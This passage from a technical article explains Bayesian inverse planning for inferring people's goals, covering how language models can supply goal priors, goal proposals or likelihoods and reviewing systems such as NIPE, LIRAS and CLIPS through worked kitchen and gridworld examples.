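# Language-model priors over goals in Bayesian inverse planning

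## Inferring goals from actions and the place of the prior

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring a person's goal from their actions. It looks for the goal that would make those actions a sensible plan, which reverses the ordinary planning problem of finding an efficient way to reach a known goal. Cognitive scientists use the method to model how people read one another's intentions, and AI researchers use it to build assistants, such as household robots, that have to guess what someone wants before they can help.

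The calculation needs a starting estimate of how likely each goal is, and researchers have often given every goal the same probability. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also supply this estimate because their training text contains many descriptions of everyday activities such as cooking and commuting. A designer can describe a situation to a language model, ask what the person in it probably wants, and convert the answer into probabilities for the calculation.

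### Bayes' rule for goals

An assistant of this kind begins with a list of candidate goals, the hypotheses about what the person is after. Each candidate needs two numbers. The goal prior is the probability of the goal before the assistant takes the person's actions into account. The likelihood is the probability that the person would act as observed if that goal were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

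P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "in proportion to". The assistant multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior probabilities of the goals.

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) conditions every term in the same rule on the environment. Its prior is the probability of a goal given the environment, so it may depend on where the person is and what is in the room, but not on what the person then did. The same limit applies to a language prior, a goal prior whose probabilities come from a language model given the context but not the actions. If the model were also given the actions, the inference would count them twice, once in the prior and again in the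 likelihood.

Ratios make it easier to compare two goals. The prior odds are how much more probable one goal is than the other before we observe the person's actions, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable those actions are under the first goal than under the second. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds.

### The Boltzmann model of action

Likelihoods could in principle come from records of people whose goals were known, but hardly anyone has such records for a particular kitchen. Inverse planning gets the numbers from an assumption instead: people tend to choose efficient ways of getting what they want. The usual formula is the Boltzmann model, which Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use in this form:

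P(action | goal) = exp(−β × C(action)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a))

Here C(action) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that starts with that action and reaches the goal, and the sum runs over every action a that the person could take at that moment. Cost can be measured in steps, minutes or effort. Actions that start low-cost plans are more probable than actions that start detours, but no action has zero probability, so a single odd move does not rule out the true goal.

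The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses the lowest-cost way to reach a goal. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) explains that when β is zero, actions are uniformly random, so an observer can learn nothing from them about the goal. When β is infinite, the person always acts optimally. Between these extremes, β determines how much evidence one action provides. According to Baker and colleagues, a high β fits shortest paths very well and erratic ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the unit of cost, since doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β.

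### Where the method comes from

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's guesses about goals follow this arithmetic. They showed 16 participants animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes with three marked goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. While the path was a shortest route to both A and B, people rated the two about equally likely. One step past the obstacle was enough for them to tell which goal the alien was heading for. People also drew on what the alien had not done, rating B less likely if the alien walked round the wall despite a gap that offered a shortcut to B. In the same year, *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) applied ordinary planning software to the problem. The method kept every goal that had an optimal plan consistent with the observed actions and discarded the rest, without weighting the goals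 it kept. This is brittle, because the actions of a person who wanders a little may fit no optimal plan for any goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaced the filter with an explicit prior and a Boltzmann likelihood, which compares the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that does not.

In the Boltzmann model, a person knows the best plan and sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out, but real people often have a bad plan to begin with. Gordon (2020), in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, describes a classic experiment in which a man with his arms full of books bumps into a closed cabinet. His failed attempt reveals his goal to an 18-month-old toddler, who walks over and opens the doors.

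*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced an algorithm for such cases, Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It models a person as a planner who can think ahead only a limited amount at a time. The planner forms a partial plan toward a promising halfway point, carries it out, and plans again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. The algorithm runs many copies of this planner, each with its own goal. As each new action arrives, it extends the copies' plans where necessary and gives more weight to the copies that match what the person did. In one maze, the algorithm correctly infers that the agent's goal is a blue gem, even though the agent uses its only key on the first door toward the gem, when it should have collected two other keys first, and so never gets there.

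In the same paper, a baseline with plain Boltzmann noise kept favouring the wrong gem after an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, because random slips make an agent fairly likely to undo a move for no reason. Across ten trajectories, the new algorithm's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, against 0.51 for the baseline. The pilot had only eight participants, but the gap is wide, and the backtracking case explains a good part of it.

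Nearly all of this work went into the likelihood. Ramírez and Geffner assumed equal priors in their tests, and so did Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in their tests of accuracy. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) kept a uniform goal prior even though its system used a language model to score what the person said. A uniform prior is sensible in a maze with coloured gems, where nobody has a reason to expect blue over red, but in a kitchen some goals are more likely than others.

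### The kitchen example

Someone comes home in the evening and walks into the kitchen. The candidate goals are making pasta, making tea and watering the plants on the balcony. Suppose a language model, told the time and the place and nothing else, gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.)

First the person fetches water. All three goals need water, and under each goal the person was just as likely to get the other things out first, so the likelihood is 0.5 for each. Multiplying the priors by this likelihood gives 0.35, 0.125 and 0.025. Dividing these by their sum, 0.5, returns the original priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the assistant has learned nothing about the goal from this action, even though it was purposeful.

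Next the person takes a step toward the balcony. This step has likelihood 0.8 if the goal is the plants and 0.1 if it is pasta or tea. The Boltzmann model gives these likelihoods if the person can move toward the stove, the balcony or the hall, and a wrong move adds two steps, one out and one back. With β at about 1.04, each wrong move is an eighth as probable as the right one, so the right move has probability 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. For pasta and tea the right move is toward the stove, so the step toward the balcony has probability 0.1.

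| | Pasta | Tea | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language prior | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| after fetching water | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| after one step toward the balcony | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| after two steps | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Uniform prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| after fetching water | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| after one step toward the balcony | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| after two steps | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

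With the language prior, pasta is still more probable than watering the plants after the first step, and the plants overtake it only after the second. With the uniform prior, the plants reach 0.80 after the first step. Whether the assistant with the language prior is too slow depends on how often people actually water plants. If that prior is right, people water plants on 50 of every 1,000 such evenings, and on 40 of those 50 their first step is toward the balcony. On 95 of the other 950 evenings, they also step toward the balcony, even though they have a different goal. Only 40 of the 135 steps toward the balcony are therefore made to water plants, a proportion of 0.30, and an assistant at 0.80 would be badly overconfident. If people instead water plants on a third of evenings, 0.80 is correct and the language prior's estimate is too low.

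The weight of a step also depends on β. If β is doubled, the likelihoods for the balcony step become about 0.97 for the plants and 0.015 for each of the other goals. One step then raises the probability of the plants from 0.05 to 0.77, which took two steps before. So if an assistant's estimates stay close to its prior for too long, the prior may be bad, or β may be too low for how purposefully people walk.

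### Goals that the actions cannot separate

The odds between pasta and tea stay the same throughout this example, unlike the odds of either goal against the plants. Pasta starts out 2.8 times as probable as tea, and the ratio is the same after the water and after two steps toward the balcony, when both goals have little probability left. Every action so far has been equally likely under both goals, so each likelihood ratio between them is 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the prior odds unchanged however many such actions are observed.

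Goals are behaviourally equivalent when they give the observed actions the same likelihood, and only the prior can then make one more probable than another. Suppose an assistant has seen a person get water and wants to set out either a saucepan for pasta or a mug for tea. If its prior is uniform, it can only guess. If the household makes tea as often as pasta but the prior favours one of them, the actions so far can't correct that error, whereas two steps toward the balcony can correct an error about how likely the person is to be watering the plants. Reaching for the tea tin distinguishes tea from pasta, but by then most of the chance to help has gone.

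Observed actions also left goals tied in one of Ramírez and Geffner's test domains, a kitchen with three goals (breakfast, lunch and dinner) where the observer could see people take objects and use appliances. With equal priors and every one of those actions visible, the true goal was always among the most probable, but on average 1.47 goals shared first place. Some of the ties may arise because their likelihood depends only on the lowest-cost plans. Others probably arise because different meals involve the same actions, such as taking out bread.

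Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a numerical reward function (a score for every state of the world) rather than pick a goal from a list, faces a worse form of the same difficulty. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that nobody can identify the true reward from behaviour in a single task, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. That literature reserves "behaviourally equivalent" for rewards that produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment. This strict equivalence is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of adding a constant to the reward everywhere, which gives the agent the same bonus whatever it does. Pasta and tea are equivalent only for the actions observed so far, and this weaker equivalence matters to an assistant because it could make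 pasta for someone who wanted tea.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir concluded that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single answer. They proposed inferring a probability distribution over rewards, with outside knowledge entering through the prior. For adventure games, they wrote a prior by hand that assumed neighbouring states have related rewards. For instance, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. Someone has to work out a hand-written prior like this for each new domain, and household life includes many domains.

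### What a language model might know about people's goals

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to assign a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Much of that text, including recipes, diaries and novels, describes what people do and why, so predicting it well requires some knowledge of which goals are common in which circumstances. A cruder version of this idea already works in a narrow setting. For a game in which observers guess the word someone is spelling with lettered blocks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based their goal prior on how often each word occurs in ordinary text. A language model could similarly estimate the prior probability of a goal such as "make pasta", and could adjust it when the description includes the time, such as seven in the morning.

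However, how often a goal appears in text may not closely match how often people pursue it. People write about what they think is worth writing about, and few record routine activities such as watering the plants.

The direct evidence so far is about activities, which are easier to record than goals. *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* (2026) reports that a language model predicted daily household activities well even without worked examples. It improved on a simple statistical baseline by more than 50 percent on one measure of how closely predicted and real sequences line up in time, though all the data came from a single home. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026), however, a language model simulating people without survey data produced daily routines that correlated at only 0.528 with those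 of real demographic groups. Supplying time-use data raised the correlation to 0.912. That rise is not very surprising, since the real routines also came from time-use data, so the lower figure is better evidence of what the language model contributes by itself.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on 32 tasks drawn from six American household surveys, covering topics such as spending, work and housing. A conventional statistical model did best on most tasks. The leading commercial language models came close, but they systematically over- and underpredicted. The language models were given the households' past behaviour, which an assistant meeting a stranger would not have. Together, the three papers make it likely that language models carry real information about what people usually do, but that their raw numbers are wrong.

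This leaves open how much ambiguity a language prior would remove for the kitchen assistant in practice, outside examples invented to make the prior look useful. It also leaves open whether the prior is calibrated, meaning that goals it assigns a 70 percent probability are the true goal 70 percent of the time. Pasta and tea both require water, so watching the person fetch water won't reveal an error in the prior's probabilities for those two goals. The designer also needs to know how much behavioural evidence should override the prior, for example when the person heads for the balcony but the prior gave that goal a probability of 0.05.

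## What a language model can contribute: prior, proposal, likelihood or whole judgement

A language prior is only one of the things a designer can take from a language model. Researchers have also used language models to list the candidate goals, to score what a person says or does, to turn a described scene into a formal model, and to give the final answer outright. These uses enter Bayes' rule at different points, and an error does different damage at each. With speech included, the rule is:

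P(goal | actions, words, scene) ∝ P(goal | scene) × P(actions | goal, scene) × P(words | goal, scene)

The scene is the situation before the person acts. For simplicity, the formula treats words and actions as independent given the goal.

### Where each contribution enters and what goes wrong

A language model serves as a prior when it supplies P(goal | scene). This factor enters the calculation once, however long the assistant watches, so an error in it stays the same size while the evidence grows. If the prior makes watering the plants eight times too improbable relative to pasta, one more step toward the balcony, with its likelihood ratio of 8, cancels the error. More observation can't correct an error in the relative probability of goals that predict the same behaviour, or raise the probability of a goal whose prior is exactly zero.

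The rule also needs a list of possible goals, and a language model can propose one. The main danger is that the list leaves out the person's actual goal. Suppose the person is going to the balcony to bring in the laundry, and the list contains only pasta, tea and plants. Each step toward the balcony raises the probability the assistant assigns to the plants, since the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one. More observation helps only if the assistant requests new proposals or reserves some probability for goals not on the list.

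Proposals can bias the result in another way. If a language model names pasta in 60 of 100 attempts and the assistant weights all 100 answers by likelihood alone, the naming frequency has become the prior, whether or not anyone intended it. A proper proposal distribution avoids this by dividing out the probability q(goal) of proposing each goal:

weight = P(goal) × P(actions | goal) / q(goal)

A proposer can be a small model. For the word-spelling game, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used simple letter-sequence statistics to suggest words and inverse planning to weigh them.

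A language model can also supply the utterance likelihood, P(words | goal, scene). In the 2024 thesis *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, for example, the language model role-plays a person with each candidate goal, and the resulting likelihoods are used in the Bayesian calculation. These likelihoods are wrong when the model misjudges what people with a given goal would say. If the person speaks once, the error enters the calculation once, and later actions can outweigh it if they distinguish between the goals. The error builds up if the person keeps using a phrase that the model misjudges.

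Errors in the action likelihood, P(actions | goal, scene), build up faster because every action contributes a factor. Suppose a language model rates each of five actions 1.5 times as probable for tea as for pasta, when in truth they are equally probable. Random errors would partly cancel, but this bias is consistent, so the errors multiply to a factor of 7.6 in favour of tea, enough to overturn prior odds of 2.8 to 1 for pasta. Observing more such actions makes the assistant more confident but no more accurate, because they provide no real evidence to offset the error. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes action likelihoods from a fine-tuned language model and reports that they are sometimes inaccurate because the model fails at planning.

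A language model used as a translator converts a description of the scene into a formal model, and a planner uses that to compute the action likelihoods. The language model supplies no probabilities itself. If the description puts the watering can on the balcony but the translation puts it under the sink, someone who walks to the balcony empty-handed seems unlikely to be going to water the plants. The planner calculates correctly from the wrong scene, and the error affects how it scores every later action. Observation helps if it exposes the mistake, as when the person picks up a can that the formal model places elsewhere. It also helps if the assistant keeps several translations and weights them by how well they explain the actions.

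Finally, a designer can ask the language model for the posterior directly, without computing a prior and likelihood separately. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this with GOOD, a system in which a language model decides which of two sets of goals is more likely given a conversation. A direct judgement can be good, but when it is bad there is no separate prior or likelihood to inspect. Nothing ensures that the model updates its answer by the right amount after another action is observed, so more observations may not correct an error.

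### NIPE: a translator in front of a planner

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, use a language model as a translator and compare this approach with using language models as direct judges. They test both on 18 short texts about Alice, a gameshow contestant trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy on an obstacle course. Each text describes the course and something Alice does, and ends with a question about how likely she is to be after each trophy. The texts come in four variants. In three, the trophies may be behind locked doors, and the variants differ in whether a key opens any door, only doors of its own colour, or only doors of a different colour. The fourth has no doors but gives distances and directions.

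GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, receives two or three worked examples and translates the text into code. Sentences about the layout become conditions on a grid map, and the program samples a map that satisfies them. Sentences about keys and doors become action definitions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for stating what each action requires and changes. Sentences about Alice become observations. The program rejects code that is invalid or won't run and samples again. A search algorithm then finds the lowest-cost plan for each trophy, and the Boltzmann model turns the costs into likelihoods.

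The goal prior has nothing to do with GPT-3.5. It is inversely proportional to the cost of the cheapest plan from the starting position:

P(goal) ∝ 1 / C(goal)

In one problem, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. Priors based only on the number of steps are 0.48 for gold, 0.32 for silver and 0.19 for bronze. Alice walks 4 steps south. Her first three steps are equally efficient for silver and bronze, so they leave the odds at 5 to 3 in favour of silver. The fourth step takes her past the silver trophy, and bronze becomes more probable than silver if that step is more than 5/3 times as probable for someone who wants bronze as for someone who wants silver. NIPE and the human participants strongly favoured bronze. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver when asked directly.

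To compare the models with human judgement, the researchers recruited 46 people and excluded six whose top choices rarely matched the majority's. Each participant saw seven texts and rated every trophy from 1 to 7. NIPE's posterior probabilities correlated with the average ratings at 0.927. When the language models rated the trophies directly, the correlation was 0.658 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did well with the simpler key rules, but its correlation was near zero when keys opened only doors of a different colour. In one such problem, Alice picks up a yellow key, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, and the bronze is behind a red one. GPT-4 rated gold and silver 6 and bronze 1, as if the yellow key opened the yellow door.

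With 18 texts, the estimates are imprecise (the 95 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 0.403 to 0.79), and the direct judges were 2023 models given a simple prompt that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Strikingly, GPT-3.5 was nearly useless as a judge but translated well enough for the whole system to track people's judgements closely.

That result does not support language priors. Ying and colleagues mention language models as common-sense priors only as future work, and those priors would be over representations of the world rather than goals. Everyday knowledge is also of little use in the gameshow. In the kitchen, by contrast, a prior based on plan cost would favour tea over pasta as strongly at dinner time as at breakfast, because tea takes less effort.

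### LIRAS: building the agent model on the fly

NIPE's designers decided in advance that Alice wants one trophy and can see the whole course. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use the language model to choose such assumptions about the agent as well. Their system, LIRAS, builds a new model for each situation from written instructions and an animation.

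The language model is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively small Google model that accepts images. It first writes the rules of the environment in PDDL, then describes the agent's possible goals, whether it can see everything, what it might believe about hidden objects, and its possible action costs. The description also includes a temperature, the inverse of β, which is 1 by default. Gemini also reads each frame of the animation one grid cell at a time, and the program works out the actions from the changes between frames.

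The inference engine, Sequential Inverse Agent Modeling, extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It lists every combination of goal, reward, cost and initial belief, and multiplies each combination's weight by the Boltzmann likelihood of each action in turn. To answer a question about goals, it adds the weights of all combinations that share a goal.

The goal prior is normally uniform over the goals that Gemini lists. When the model includes rewards, the prior instead gives more probability to goals with a high reward and a short path. Gemini therefore proposes the goals and shapes the likelihood through the costs and the temperature, but it never assigns a probability to a goal.

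The researchers compared LIRAS with people on three families of animations. In the first, a student looks for lunch among food trucks, some of them out of sight, and observers judge what the student believes and wants. In the second, an astronaut crosses different terrains and may collect packages on the way, and observers judge the cost of each terrain and the value of each package. Published averages of human judgements already existed for both. The third family consists of mazes with keys and gems under five sets of rules. The researchers recruited 20 people for each set of rules and excluded 13 of the 100 for giving every option a high rating.

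The table gives correlations with average human judgements. In the middle column, Gemini builds the same formal models but answers the question itself, without the inference engine. In the last column, o3, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, judges directly.

| Judgement | LIRAS | Gemini answers from the same models | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
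| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Maze: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maze: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Maze: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Maze: keys open other colours | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Maze: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

On average the full system reaches 0.77, while Gemini answering from the same models reaches 0.24, so the formal models were evidently good enough but Gemini could not do the inference from them. The advantage over o3 is less even. LIRAS is far ahead on the food trucks and the astronaut's rewards, but o3 is slightly ahead on three of the nine judgements. Both comparison models are old, and a current one might judge these scenes much better. LIRAS has little room to improve on the mazes, because ratings from the two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.73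 to 0.80.

One pair of maze problems uses the same animation under two rules. The player walks up and then right, away from the nearest blue keys. When each key could open only one door, people and LIRAS favoured gem B, which needs no key, because a player seeking another gem would have taken a nearer key. When keys were reusable, people and LIRAS rated gems A and B about equally, because a single key on the right opens both doors on the way to A. o3 rated A and B about equally under the first rule and favoured B under the second. Changing the rule changed which plans were efficient, and therefore the likelihoods, but not the prior.

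Ying and colleagues found some invented details and syntax errors in Gemini's output, and LIRAS needed repeated checks and resampling to get models that ran. Such checks won't catch a rule that is wrong but runs. Like NIPE, LIRAS used one model per scene, so its probabilities don't account for uncertainty about the translation. The researchers also gave it the possible actions and the grid size, and nobody can specify these as neatly for a real kitchen.

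### Counting the same action twice

A designer who wants a prior from a language model can spoil it by including the observed action in the prompt. Suppose the kitchen assistant prompts the model with "It is evening, and someone in the kitchen has just stepped toward the balcony. What do they want?" A model that handles this well will return something near the posterior of 0.52 for pasta, 0.19 for tea and 0.30 for the plants, rather than the prior of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the assistant then uses those figures as a prior and multiplies them by the likelihood of the step, it counts the step twice.

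The likelihood ratio between plants and pasta should be 8, but double counting makes it 8 × 8 = 64, so the assistant is as confident after one step as it should be after two. The prior odds are 1 to 14, so plants should still be behind pasta, at 8 to 14. Instead they are ahead at 64 to 14, and their probability is 0.77 when it should be 0.30.

Doubling β also raised the probability of the plants to 0.77 after one step, so someone who sees only the assistant's final probabilities can't tell double counting from a β that is too high. A designer might respond by lowering β, which would make the first few answers look reasonable but leave the double counting in place. The size of the error also depends on the language model. If the action shifts its probabilities only slightly, the combined ratio falls between 8 and 64. If the action is equally likely under two goals, the ratio stays at 1 and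 double counting does no harm.

A prompt can contain evidence of actions without describing them. A photograph taken after a person steps toward the balcony door shows them beside it, and "someone is holding a full watering can" implies that they have picked it up. A system that asks for a new prior at every moment, using the current scene, will therefore include the whole history of actions in the prior. The starting position may also result from earlier actions, and a designer can count it in the prior or the likelihood, but not both.

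If a language model only proposes goals, showing it the actions does not distort the odds among the goals it lists, provided that their priors come from elsewhere. The actions do affect which goals it lists, and some may be missing. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach, with a prompt that asks for goals in perfect agreement with the given information. If the assistant uses the frequency of the proposals as the prior, it counts the evidence twice, and dividing by q(goal) corrects this.

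### Telling a language prior from a disguised posterior

A true language prior can't depend on what the person did. To test for this, researchers can replace the recorded actions with others the person could have taken, keep the time, starting scene and list of goals the same, and elicit the numbers again.

In the kitchen example, the tester could replace the step toward the balcony with a step toward the stove, which has likelihood 0.8 under the pasta and tea goals and 0.1 under the plants goal. A true language prior gives the plants 0.05 in both versions, while a disguised posterior gives them about 0.30 after the balcony step and about 0.007 after the stove step. Language models often vary their answers to the same prompt, so the tester should repeat each version and check whether the difference between versions exceeds that variation. If it doesn't, the test gives no sign that the actions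 in the prompt affected the prior. If it does, the designer should remove everything that happened after the starting moment and elicit the prior again.

If a published system cannot be rerun, its prompt and the prompt's place in the algorithm are usually enough to identify the language model's role. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) elicit hypotheses and their probabilities before the first action, using a prompt that describes only the available restaurants. Their system, LAIP, therefore has a true language-model prior, although the main results of the first experiment use a uniform prior instead.

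LAIP is the only system in the table below that elicits a prior from a language model. CLIPS is the instruction-following assistant by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and BIP-ALM is the system that Jin and colleagues tested on their own benchmark. BIP-ALM compares two hypotheses at a time with a formula that has no term for the goal prior, so it effectively treats the goals as equally probable beforehand.

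| System | Language model's job | Goal prior |
|---|---|---|
| NIPE | Translator | Inversely proportional to plan cost |
| LIRAS | Translator; proposal of goals | Uniform, or based on rewards and path costs |
| CLIPS | Utterance likelihood | Uniform |
| BIP-ALM | Translator; action likelihood | Equal for the two goals compared |
| AutoToM | Proposal; action and utterance likelihood | No prompt elicits one |
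| LAIP | Proposal; prior; action likelihood | Language prior or uniform |
| GOOD | Proposal; direct judge | Not separate from the judgement |

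## Instructions and actions as joint evidence: the CLIPS assistant

People who ask for help often leave out part of what they want. Someone laying a table puts down three plates, says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and expects three of each. The helper has to infer the number from the plates. This request is one of the test problems for CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), the assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built to combine evidence from instructions and actions. CLIPS uses its language model only to estimate the probability of an instruction given a plan, and its goal prior is uniform.

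### From a goal to a sentence

CLIPS models how a person's goal shapes their actions and words, and it works backwards from both to infer the goal.

The person starts with one goal from a fixed list, then forms a joint plan of their own actions and the ones they expect from the assistant. The plan follows the Boltzmann model, with costs that include both parties' effort. Treating two agents as one planner is a simplification from cognitive science. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) calls it the "Imagined We", since each partner only imagines the shared mind. With this simplification, the assistant doesn't have to model what the person thinks the assistant thinks, and so on without end.

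The person may speak at any moment. CLIPS looks some steps ahead in the plan and keeps only the salient actions, the ones worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. A random subset of at most three or four of these actions forms a command, which is a formal statement such as "hand over to me a key that is blue". To link the command to ordinary English, CLIPS prompts the language model with 12 or 18 examples of commands paired with sentences, followed by the new command. It then takes the probability that the model assigns to the sentence the person actually said.

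Several commands could lie behind one sentence, so CLIPS adds up their contributions:

P(utterance | plan) = Σ P(utterance | command) × P(command | plan)

The sum runs over every command that the plan could produce, which lets the assistant handle incomplete requests. In one test problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two. A plan that uses two red keys can produce a command that mentions only one, so the request fits that plan, and CLIPS fetches both keys.

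One weakness of scoring sentences this way is that language-model probabilities often depend on irrelevant features such as typos and text length, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. CLIPS is partly protected because it scores the same sentence against every command. A typo lowers all the scores, but any reduction that is proportionally the same for every command cancels when the assistant compares goals.

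Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used two OpenAI base models, curie and davinci-002, because base models spread their probabilities more widely than post-trained ones. An overconfident model could give one natural wording nearly all the probability and another almost none, and the assistant would then infer too much from a person's choice of words.

### Updating the weights

CLIPS keeps a weight for each candidate goal. When the person acts or speaks, it multiplies the weight by the probability of what it observed:

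new weight = old weight × P(utterance | plan) × P(person's action | plan)

If the person says nothing, the utterance factor drops out. The weights, scaled to add up to one, are the posterior.

The full calculation also accounts for uncertainty about the person's action costs and rationality. In the gridworld, the simpler of two test environments, each goal comes with four possible sets of action costs, because some people would rather leave more of the work to the assistant. CLIPS also considers 33 values of the rationality parameter β, from 1/8 to 32, and updates their probabilities as it observes the person. There are few enough combinations to calculate every one exactly.

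### One request and three red keys

In the gridworld, a person wants one of four coloured gems, many of them behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The assistant can carry keys and unlock doors but can't pick up gems. In one problem, the map has three red keys, and the person takes a few steps and says "Can you pass me the red key?"

The language model's score doesn't identify which red key the person means, because CLIPS removes the names of individual objects from the commands before scoring the sentence. A plan that uses key 1 and a plan that uses key 2 lead to the same command, "hand over to me a key that is red", so the sentence gets the same probability from both.

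The plans for the four gems differ. Someone who could reach a gem without a red key from the assistant would be very unlikely to ask for one, so the request counts against that gem. The person's steps distinguish the remaining gems, since a step that starts an efficient route to one may be a detour on the way to another. CLIPS infers that the person wants the yellow gem and fetches key 2, which the efficient plan for that gem uses. An assistant that used only the words of the request might just as well bring key 1 or key 4.

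The uniform prior did no harm here because the likelihoods were enough to separate the goals. Words and actions often rule out different goals, so together they can leave one candidate where each alone would leave two or three.

### Choosing how to help

The assistant doesn't have to settle on one goal before it acts. For each action available to it, CLIPS works out the expected cost, which is the cost of reaching each goal after that action, weighted by the goal's posterior probability:

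expected cost(action) = Σ P(goal | evidence) × cost(goal, action)

CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. In another gridworld problem, the person asks CLIPS to open a red door, and doors 2 and 3 are both red. The blue gem is the most probable goal, and door 2 is on the most efficient route to it, but opening door 2 would put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. CLIPS opens door 3 because a slightly longer route to the blue gem is a minor drawback compared with losing access to the green one.

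Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this rule with an alternative that draws one goal at random from the posterior and follows the plan for it. On the same problem, the alternative opened door 2 66 percent of the time. Across all the problems, its plans were 9 percent longer in the gridworld and 22 percent longer in the household simulator. It did better in the one gridworld problem where the person's inefficient actions led CLIPS to infer the wrong goal. CLIPS confidently gave the wrong help there, while the random rule sometimes gave the right help by chance.

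### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

The joint plan includes the assistant's actions, but an assistant that scores them will draw false conclusions about what the person wants. An observer watching two people cook together, however, should score both people's actions, because what either cook does is a clue to the dish.

In the kitchen example, the language prior made pasta 2.8 times as probable as tea. Suppose the joint plan for pasta has the assistant fetch a saucepan now, while tea needs no help, so the assistant waits with probability 0.1 if the goal is pasta and 0.8 if it is tea. The assistant is unsure and waits. If it counts its own waiting as evidence, it multiplies the odds of tea against pasta by 8, which makes tea 2.9 times as probable as pasta. After a second turn of waiting, tea is 23 times as probable, even though the person has done nothing. The assistant is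 then more likely to keep waiting, because it infers that the person probably needs no help.

The mistake is to treat the assistant's action as if the person's plan had caused it. The assistant chose to wait because of its own uncertainty, and it would have waited whichever dish the person had in mind. In the language of causal inference, the action is an intervention, meaning that someone sets it from outside, and it therefore carries no information about its usual causes. An outside observer multiplies three factors for each goal:

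P(goal) × P(person's actions | plan) × P(assistant's actions | plan)

The assistant has to leave out the last one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperation used the observer's formula for agents who were themselves taking part.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument in general form with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program that learns from records of the expert will correctly conclude that the box the expert opens contains the prize. The program then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. If it picks one at random and treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still one half. In general, an agent can't learn from its own actions,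 only from their effects. If the kitchen assistant brings a saucepan and the person puts it back in the cupboard, the assistant should count that response as evidence, because it is the person's action.

A language-model prior could reintroduce the error. Suppose the assistant has put a saucepan on the stove, and the system then uses a language model to get a new prior from the current scene. The model is likely to give pasta more probability because of the saucepan, even though the assistant put it there. Basing the prior on a description of the scene before anyone acted avoids this, and also avoids counting the person's actions twice.

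### What an instruction adds

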